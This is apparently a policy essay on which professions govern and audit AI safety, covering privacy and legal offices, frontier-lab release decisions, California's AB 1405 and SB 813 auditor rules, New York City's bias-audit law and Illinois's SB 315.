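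Privacy officers have a practical advantage because many already ran impact assessments, in which a project team describes what it will do with personal data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. Adding questions about AI takes much less work than inventing a new procedure. IBM gave the job of responsible AI to its Chief Privacy Office, later renamed the office, and extended the system it had built for privacy assessments. At Randstad, a staffing company, the joint legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and brought in IT. The department still runs AI governance, working closely with a data ethics team.

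The privacy profession has used this history to claim AI governance work. IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* argues that much of AI governance builds on what privacy professionals have done for years. A November 2026 IAPP headline was bolder: "Why privacy law, not AI law, will govern AI agents". That claim is plausible for an agent that reads customers' emails, but much less so for a model that helps someone make a pathogen from published research, because that need not involve personal data.

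Small budgets limit what these departments can do. About two-thirds of the organisations where privacy or legal staff led AI governance had budgets for it under $100,000. That is less than a third of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for the price of the most basic audit of a frontier developer. Such a department can check how its company uses a model, but it must rely largely on the developer's claims about what the model can do.

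Chief legal officers make a broader claim. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (2026) calls them the "central authority for non-financial risk". Of its 1,049 participants, 64% oversee compliance, and the role also covers ethics, privacy and cybersecurity. The survey summary has no figure for AI governance, but it helps explain why lawyers win work in Abbott's workplace arena. Among participants, 84% report directly to the chief executive and 79% almost always attend board meetings, so they can raise a problem with people who can stop a product. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to persuade product managers instead.

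### Who approves a release at a frontier lab?

Published policies at frontier labs give executives the final decision, usually after advice from technical staff. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk.

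A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process. In September 2024, the company made the committee independent of management and said its members could delay a release until the company dealt with their safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chaired it. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. The committee therefore represented three of the professions that claim AI safety work, but only one of its four members was a lawyer.

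Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. The company had announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, would replace Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in that role. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability.

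None of these policies gives the general counsel the final decision. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model, but lets the company choose who decides. Lawyers at the labs are therefore formally advisers. They may have more power in practice, because a chief executive would find it hard to approve a release after the general counsel had warned in writing that it breached the framework.

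Research on law firms suggests that lawyers don't always limit themselves to advising on technical work. Sako, Qian and Attolini analysed nearly 1.7 million job advertisements from the British and American legal sectors between 2014 and 2020, along with lawyers' jobs outside those sectors, in *Future of professional work* (*Journal of Professions and Organization*, 2022). They expected a profession that guards its boundaries to give digital tasks to its own members or to subordinates such as paralegals, and a more open profession to share them with data scientists. They treated the United States as the guarded case because American rules generally forbid lawyers to own a firm jointly with other professionals, which England and Wales have allowed since a 2007 law.

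As the theory predicts, American employers asked for digital skills more often than British ones, by 1.2 percentage points in advertisements for lawyers and 1.5 points for other legal staff. But the theory also predicts that British firms would seek these skills more often in their non-legal staff, and in the regression American firms sought them more often there too, by 4.0 points. American firms may have wanted more digital skills from everyone, which would weaken the evidence for a difference in professional control.

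The comparison with AI labs is also limited because lawyers own law firms and can hire data scientists on their own terms. At a frontier lab, researchers founded the company or lead its main work, so lawyers have little chance of putting researchers under their authority. More likely, researchers will judge the model and lawyers will control what the company promises and reports about it.

### Do companies shape the laws they obey?

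Controlling those documents could matter a great deal if Lauren Edelman was right about how organisations respond to law. Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers recommended these as protection against lawsuits, although the courts had not yet said that a complaint procedure would protect an employer.

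In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures provided. In a 2011 study of more than 1,000 federal court opinions, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted structures like these procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

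The early steps fit AI safety frameworks even better than they fit civil rights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks voluntarily in 2023 and 2024, before California required them. The state then let the companies set the most important standards. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment.

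In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which makes a company's own framework legally binding. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the protections were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

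Companies can also separate the promises a state can enforce from those it cannot. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This usefully lets researchers propose ambitious standards without legal risk, but California may be unable to enforce the more ambitious promises.

Edelman's account fits less well in other respects. Researchers wrote many of the early frameworks because they feared what the models might do, rather than because lawyers feared lawsuits. The last step in the account, in which courts accept the paperwork as proof of good conduct, is still a prediction for AI. California can penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk, its whistleblower protections help employees contradict their employer's official account, and New York's new office can supply its own definitions.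 Whether the theory holds will depend heavily on whether officials ask for the test results behind a framework or only check that the framework exists.

### Confidentiality and its price

The lawyers' best argument for holding this work is that they can tell an executive that a release would be illegal, and name the penalty, where an ethicist might call it unwise. Lawyers also answer to someone besides their employer, since a state can disbar them for misconduct. Professional rules require a company's lawyer to report certain serious violations to higher management and, if necessary, the board.

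Lawyers can also offer confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege protects private communications made to get legal advice, and in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court applied it to what employees tell their company's lawyers. An engineer who made a dangerous mistake may be more candid in such a conversation than in an email that a plaintiff could later use in court.

But the lawyer's client is the company, not the people its model might harm. California, where several frontier labs are based, lets lawyers break a confidence to prevent death or serious injury only if a criminal act would cause it. A lawyer who learned that a model was dangerous but legal to release could warn the board and resign, but generally could not warn the public.

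Privilege can also hide findings, as it has in cybersecurity. It may cover an analysis of why an incident happened if a lawyer commissioned the analysis in order to give legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't avoid reporting an incident by telling its lawyer first. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One had its law firm direct the outside investigation, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the resulting report because the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the cybersecurity field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers who hoped to keep such material out of court often told investigators to leave out recommendations or write no report at all.

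The same habit would be worse in AI safety, where a lab may hold the only logs that explain a failure, and other developers' models may share the flaw. Abolishing privilege would not solve this, because companies might then investigate less. SB 53 offers a partial alternative by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, so the state learns of incidents while companies keep some secrecy. American aviation law goes further and bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board can publish its view of the cause and other airlines can learn from it.

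## How did California decide who may audit AI?

SB 53 requires a large AI developer to follow its own safety framework, but not to hire anyone to check that it does. An earlier version of the bill would have required an independent audit every year. Legislators removed a similar requirement from a 2025 law on companion chatbots before passing it. By July 2026, no bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law in California, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

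California instead decided who could do such audits before deciding who had to have one. On 9 September 2026 it enacted AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which requires the state to prepare rules for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). They became chapters 178 and 179 of that year's statutes.

### The 2025 bills

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 1405 in February 2025. The California news organisation CalMatters lists the bill's successive drafts in its bill database, on the page *AB 1405* (2026). Under the bill, anyone doing an AI audit required by state law would first have to enrol with the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the state's Department of Technology. The first draft asked auditors which types of AI they were "qualified to audit". In April, legislators changed this to the types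 they were "enrolling to audit". The new wording was more accurate because the bill did not define a qualification.

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep patient records. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show it then became a plan for the Attorney General to approve private organisations that would certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Even the weaker version would have made certificates valuable to developers, and therefore made the right to issue them valuable to any profession that got it. The Senate Appropriations Committee stopped the bill in 2025, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's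 *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

AB 1405 got further, passing the Assembly by 62 votes to 4 in June 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it in August. GovOps expected the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

### "Virtually non-existent"

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations thought AB 1405 came too early. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources for complex audits. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) raised the same three problems and preferred impact assessments, which companies can usually do themselves.

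The objection had some merit, since accountants concede that AI assurance has no settled criteria. But AB 1405 only governed who could do the audits that other laws might require, and did not require any itself. The trade associations also represent companies that would have to pay for audits. Auditors, meanwhile, have little reason to agree on standards for a service that few people buy.

In their letter, the Chamber and its allies also described an auditor they could accept, one who is independent and certified, follows professional standards, keeps clients' secrets and faces legal consequences for negligence. Whether or not the associations had accountants in mind, a CPA fits this description much better than an AI evaluator with a good reputation but no licence.

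Supporters made a more practical case. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that many companies facing new risk-assessment rules had never hired an auditor for this purpose, and that a public list of auditors would help them. Some supporters also stood to gain business. A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, backed AB 1405, and Eticas, which audits algorithms, backed SB 813.

### What the accountants wanted

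The California Board of Accountancy, the state agency that licenses CPAs, opposed AB 1405, according to CalMatters' *California Board of Accountancy*. The entry is undated but uses the bill's older title, which referred to the "enrollment" of auditors, so the board probably took its position before 25 August 2026, when amendments changed the title and gave accountants separate treatment. The Senate's list of opponents from that day does not include the board. The board may have dropped its opposition after seeing the amendments, but its absence from the list doesn't prove that.

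The board's likely reasons appear in Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting*, a short summary of a board meeting on AB 1405, SB 813 and three other AI bills. Members raised concerns about the criteria, oversight and professional standards for AI auditors who are not CPAs, compared with the rules CPAs must follow. The summary doesn't connect these concerns to the board's formal position, but they fit the 2025 draft well. Under that draft, a person with no licence, exam or outside reviewer could have enrolled and sold an "audit" in competition with a CPA who had all three. A regulator that protects clients from bad auditors has good reason to worry about this, though stricter rules would also protect the CPAs it licenses from competition.

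The California Society of CPAs (CalCPA), a membership association, lobbied more broadly. In its 2026 legislative packet, CalCPA (2026) asked lawmakers to pass a resolution marking 125 years since California made public accounting a licensed profession. It also listed AI and sustainability reporting together as emerging areas of state policy, and described assurance as part of building trust in both. American accountants had lost most of the assurance work in sustainability reporting to engineers and consultants, which gave them a recent reason to approach lawmakers early.

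### The commission that disappeared

In 2026 Bauer-Kahan and McNerney worked together on two bills. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would register AI auditors, and McNerney's SB 813 would create a commission to write the standards those auditors applied. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported both, calls them companion bills in its letter *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026). Successive drafts of SB 813 gave roles to different professions.

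| Version of SB 813 | Who would be in charge | Accountants | Other people with a guaranteed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney General | None | None |
| Before June 2026 | Eight-member commission | None | An ethics expert, the state's emergency services director, and people from AI, research, labour and civil society |
| 16 June 2026 | Seven-member commission | A seat for the accountancy board's president or a designee | Two AI businesses, an academic expert on AI safety, and people from labour and civil society |
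| After the hearing on 1 July | Seven-member commission | A seat for an accountant with experience of AI assurance | The same groups |
| Enacted | GovOps | None by name | Engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts", in working groups |

The Attorney General, or a designee, also had a seat in every version of the commission. The June rewrite removed the ethics expert and the emergency services director, and added the head of the accountancy board. Nothing suggests that legislators traded the ethics seat for the accountancy seat, but the bill became law without guaranteeing ethicists a say in setting AI standards. Members of the earlier commission could not work for AI companies, whereas the June version reserved two seats for businesses that develop or use AI.

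At the hearing on 1 July, McNerney agreed to replace the board president with a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". The new member would have spoken for accountants, whereas the board's president is there to protect the public.

Other amendments used the accountants' vocabulary. The commission's minimum standards would cover both the "operational effectiveness" of an AI system and the "design and implementation of internal controls". The commission would also have to align its work with existing assurance standards where practicable, and accept existing assurance reports that met its requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to feedback from unnamed stakeholders, who seem most likely to have been accountants.

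The Chamber of Commerce now objected to the commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It said that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet, a trade association, warned that California's definition of good practice might conflict with those of other states.

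The Chamber was right that the task was broad, although the commission could have relied on working groups, as the committee suggested. A later draft dropped the commission and gave its remaining duties to GovOps. The two tiers of state standards also disappeared. One would have set minimum requirements for complying with state law, and the other would have recognised AI systems that substantially exceeded them. Business groups had opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing lacked standards, and the enacted laws do not require the state to write any.

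Accountants still headed the list of people GovOps had to consult in the previous draft, but the final rewrite removed them and left only "AI auditors". It also redefined a covered audit. In the previous draft, an auditor would judge whether an AI system met the minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security needed to comply with state law. In the final text, the auditor examines the controls around the system, which suits accountants' training much better.

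### What counts as a covered audit?

AB 1405 was revived in August 2026 with the same definition. A covered AI audit is one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" and is "necessary for compliance with state law". From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with GovOps. On 30 August the Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 10 and the Assembly approved the changes by 60 to 6.

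Unlike the 2025 definition, this one includes audits that a company buys voluntarily. But it is narrower in another respect, because the 2025 bill covered any audit of an AI system that a state law required, including a direct test of a model.

Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to test every major model for hacking ability before release. An outside firm that checks whether the developer has a working procedure for this is conducting a covered audit. An evaluator who runs the hacking tests probably isn't, because they are examining the model itself. Bias tests on hiring software are harder to classify. A company might need them to comply with discrimination law, but someone who compares error rates between groups is not obviously auditing a "control" or a "process".

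Anthropic supported AB 1405 as a "simple but important step", but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, calling for qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. An organisation could probably run these tests without registering in California, as long as it did not also assess whether the developer's controls met state law.

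Read literally, the ban also covers people who are not outside auditors, because it applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit and the definition no longer mentions an independent third party. It could cover a developer's own compliance staff, or a law firm reviewing whether a client's procedures satisfy SB 53. Legislators probably intended neither result, since employees could never meet the law's independence rules when checking their own employer. The statute does not define "audit", so GovOps may have to.

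AB 1405 also sets no specific penalty for working without registration. GovOps can remove auditors from the list, but this only affects those who registered. The Attorney General might be able to pursue unregistered auditors under California's general law against unfair business practices.

### What an auditor has to show

To register, an auditor gives GovOps its contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits, any relevant certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. An auditor can register without certifications, and the law does not require a degree, an exam or minimum experience.

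AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to ensure that the people on each audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it, including any specialist expertise it needs. Judging the team as a whole is sensible, since hardly anyone has all the skills needed to audit a frontier developer. But the auditor decides whether the team meets this standard, and GovOps does not have to check before the audit begins.

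The final text is stricter than the 2025 draft in some ways and looser in others.

| | AB 1405 in July 2025 | AB 1405 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Proof of method | A procedure detailed enough for an outsider to assess, with documents supporting the auditor's claims | References to any standards used, and a description of the basis for the auditor's claims |
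| Competence of the team | No specific rule | The team must have the necessary skills between them |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |
| Taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned during the audit |
| Client's secrets | Detailed confidentiality rules | No specific rule |
| GovOps's powers | Receive complaints and pass them to other agencies | Also investigate, remove auditors and refer cases to the Attorney General |
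| Licensed accountants | The same rules as everyone else | Partly separate rules |

The new rule on auditors taking jobs with clients is a real loss because it does little about the career ties between evaluators and frontier developers. An auditor can now join the client the day after finishing the audit, provided the two did not discuss the job during it.

The lack of confidentiality rules is more surprising, because business groups had complained that the 2025 bill did too little to protect their secrets. Companies can still write confidentiality into a contract. They may also prefer to hire CPAs, whose professional code already requires it.

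Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This reasonably answers the complaint that standards did not exist, but it makes the requirement weakest for frontier models, where auditors have the fewest agreed methods.

### The accountants' separate route

Licensed accountants must register like everyone else, pay the fee, follow recognised industry standards where these exist, keep their records for ten years and leave employees free to report misconduct. But the law treats them as already meeting the requirements for what an audit report must contain and those for independence, objectivity and the competence of the team.

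Accountants qualify for this treatment only if they hold a current California licence or other legal authority to practise there, and firms need a permit. Both must comply with California's Accountancy Act, the AICPA's code of professional conduct and its attestation standards, which govern reports on subjects such as a company's controls. Their reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 requires, such as the limits of the audit, but can do so in the profession's usual form.

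The accountants' route also covers a firm's employees when they act within the scope of the firm's permit. If an AI engineer leaves a small testing company for a large accounting firm and keeps auditing the same kinds of controls, the AICPA's rules replace the state's rules on independence and competence. The engineer's knowledge of AI is the same in both jobs, and the accounting firm may not have had any AI specialists before.

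A fair argument for this arrangement is that accountants already have detailed independence rules, and following two overlapping sets would cost money without necessarily making audits better. The AICPA's code also requires professional competence, so a CPA who knows nothing about AI can't rely on the licence alone. The weakness is that the part of AB 1405 that accountants are treated as meeting also lets GovOps adopt further professional standards, including on competence. If GovOps required every team to include someone who had tested frontier models, the text would support two readings. An accounting firm could argue that the rule did not apply to it, and GovOps could reply that the firm must follow "all applicable professional standards", including the new one.

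Accountants are also disciplined differently. GovOps can investigate a complaint about an ordinary registered auditor and remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. If GovOps determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

The board has a stronger sanction, because an accountant who loses a licence loses much more than AI work. But it has no special knowledge of AI, and a complaint might depend on whether a model was tested properly. The order is also odd, because GovOps must determine that a violation occurred before the board investigates it. The law does not make clear whether GovOps can remove an accountant from the registry while the board is still investigating.

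### Which settlement is this?

In Abbott's terms, the two laws come closest to an incomplete division of labour. AB 1405 lets accountants and other auditors do the same work under partly separate rules, so it divides supervision more than tasks. SB 813 could divide the tasks as well, because it defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Accountants might then check companies' controls while technical evaluators judged the models, although an accounting firm could apply to do both.

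The laws also create a mild form of closure. An auditor needs a registration number to assess compliance controls, but anyone can get one by supplying the information, paying the fee and agreeing to the rules. GovOps must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Customers may overlook this disclaimer, especially as auditors must display their numbers in advertisements.

In 2025 a bill treated accountants like any newcomer, but a year later they had secured their own rules and, largely, their own disciplinary body. They did not get exclusive rights, and their advantage applies only to compliance audits. Alignment specialists and engineers gained something less definite, a guaranteed place in the working groups that will advise GovOps on IVOs. SB 813 doesn't define an "AI safety expert", so GovOps will have to choose between people with very different training.

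### What GovOps still has to decide

GovOps must write the rules for IVOs by 1 January 2028, a year before the auditor registry has to open. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and explain the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. GovOps must consider whether applicants have staff with "sufficient technical expertise" and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge companies market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. GovOps also needs procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

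The definitions in SB 813 will make this harder. An IVO is a kind of AI auditor, defined as someone who conducts covered audits. Yet under another clause, an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. GovOps will have to decide whether a group that only tests models can qualify. If it can't, some of the people who know most about frontier models may have to add compliance audits to their work or leave the role to others.

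Fees could affect who registers as much as credentials do. AB 1405 caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which GovOps estimated at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 100 auditors covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small group of researchers might not register. The Legislature could prevent that by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

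Demand for audits is also uncertain. SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit, and the legal shield from the 2025 bill is gone. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Unless California requires audits, as Illinois now does for large frontier developers, registered auditors will depend on companies that choose to be audited.

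## Whom do other governments recognise as competent?

California regulated AI auditors before it required anyone to hire one, whereas New York City had already required audits while setting almost no conditions on who may carry them out. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain hiring software to pay for a bias audit every year. Enforcement began in July 2023, so researchers have had time to study the effects of requiring audits while leaving auditors' qualifications vague.

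### New York City's bias audits

The law covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An auditor works out how often the software favours people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then compares the rates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is:

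0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

This is the limit in the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use as a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 can lead to closer scrutiny. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, unless another discrimination law forbids it.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. But the department keeps no list of approved auditors, and its guidance does not mention a degree, a licence or experience.

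In the department's *Public Comments* on the proposed rules, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, urged the city to set standards for auditors. Others wanted looser rules. According to the department's *Hearing Transcript*, one witness asked the city to accept a company's own experts if they had not worked on the software, as an earlier draft would have done. The witness argued that these experts would know the company's systems best. The city excluded a company's own experts but did not specify what outside auditors should know.

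### Four jobs called "auditor"

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, and on 46 public comments on the city's draft rules. The researchers sent 42 invitations and held the interviews between July 2023 and January 2024.

The interviewees offered four services. Some prepared companies for an audit, for example by organising their data. Some did the audit and wrote the report, while others also advised on how to reduce bias. Two offered to certify that an audit had been done properly. Law firms also took part, and could give clients legal advice alongside the audit.

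They also disagreed about what an auditor is. Two rejected the title because they thought auditors must not advise their clients. Others saw no conflict, and one said working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had used another department of their own organisation for the audit, although the city's guidance says an employer's staff are not independent.

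With no required qualification, the interviewees relied on their existing training, citing social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. One organisation followed ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard written for accountants. In Abbott's terms, each group treated the new task as a case to which its own abstract knowledge applied.

One auditor pointed out that the city's guidance gives almost no instructions on how to sample a client's data, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Interviewees also said that auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't even settle whether to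 audit the software alone or the whole hiring process around it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the two research organisations behind the interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing system that made hiring fairer. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the draft rules, so they were not neutral observers. Interviews with 17 people are also more useful for identifying possible problems than for measuring how common they are.

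### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and find out what employers had published. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

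| | Employers searched | Audit reports | Notices telling applicants about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These numbers do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer must publish an audit only if the software "substantially" assists its decisions, and the employer itself decides whether it does. Two firms can use identical software, but only one will need an audit if the other's managers give the software's score less weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

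Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer has a good reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it could help a rejected applicant to sue, while the city's fines start at $500.

### The quality of the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

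Some of the audits were very weak. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not show anything about how the software treats real people. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

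Missing data was the most common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To show how much it could matter, the researchers calculated how far each group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing data belonged to that group. If *n* people in a group applied, *s* of them advanced and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

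Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants had not given their sex. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150). If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. The figure falls to 28% if the people with missing data resemble the other applicants.

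The lead author, Marissa Gerchick, works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

### What vague qualifications explain

Employers' freedom to exempt themselves explains much of the shortage of audits, and weak enforcement probably explains some of the rest, so stricter qualifications would not have fixed it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) discusses a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one.

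The lack of qualifications better explains the confusion over what auditors do and the tests on random numbers. Nobody can say how much a licence would have helped, because no similar city required licensed auditors over the same period. A statistician would have spotted the problem with random scores at once, but a licensed CPA is not necessarily a statistician.

Three small specialist firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the 44 reports. At the time of the interviews, the management consulting firms that offered AI audits under other laws, including European ones, were not doing them under Local Law 144.

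But accountants' methods have spread to auditors who are not accountants. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by Lam, Lange and colleagues, who had done bias audits under the law, proposes a "criterion audit". The auditor turns the law into fixed criteria and judges the evidence against each one, much as in a financial audit. The criteria go beyond the required arithmetic, because a table of ratios cannot capture every way software may harm applicants.

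### Illinois and "generally accepted" standards

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year and includes a competence requirement. Developers must start in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test the model.

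The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the term "generally accepted auditing standards" for their rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules do not cover AI, and a CPA firm would more naturally apply the profession's attestation standards. The audit report also uses terms familiar to accountants, such as "material deviations" and "internal controls".

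The law firms' summaries of the competence requirement are less precise than the bill. Skadden writes that the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the requirement in similar terms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the bill became law, sets a requirement that large firms could meet more easily. It requires "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have that expertise. If the final wording is the same, an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists, without having to put anyone who understands frontier models in charge.

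A lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. This makes one person visibly responsible, much as an engineer is after putting a professional seal on the plans for a bridge. But the lead auditor may have no licence to lose, unless they are a CPA or belong to another licensed profession.

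The developer chooses the auditor, and the bill contains no procedure for the state to approve the choice. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the work to take place on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but could make it harder to review the auditor's work later. Redacted reports go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, neither of which regulates auditors.

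*Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade association, called the bill "an impossible compliance burden" and objected that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist for this work. Business groups had made the same complaint in California. The complaint has more force in Illinois, because developers there must buy an audit. But they have until 2028, and the requirement gives auditors a new reason to agree on standards.

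The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* suggests that the emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. It also points out that some developers' safety frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor, however competent, can show a company has broken.

Supporters of the law expect accountants to benefit. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed SB 315, said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026) that developers could use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, the four largest accounting firms. He thought they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. The law allows either choice, but the audit mainly covers controls and compliance, and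 developers' boards already know how to hire accounting firms for that work.

Virginia has not yet chosen an approach. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A licensing bill could follow in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, so it is describing a policy it helped to promote.

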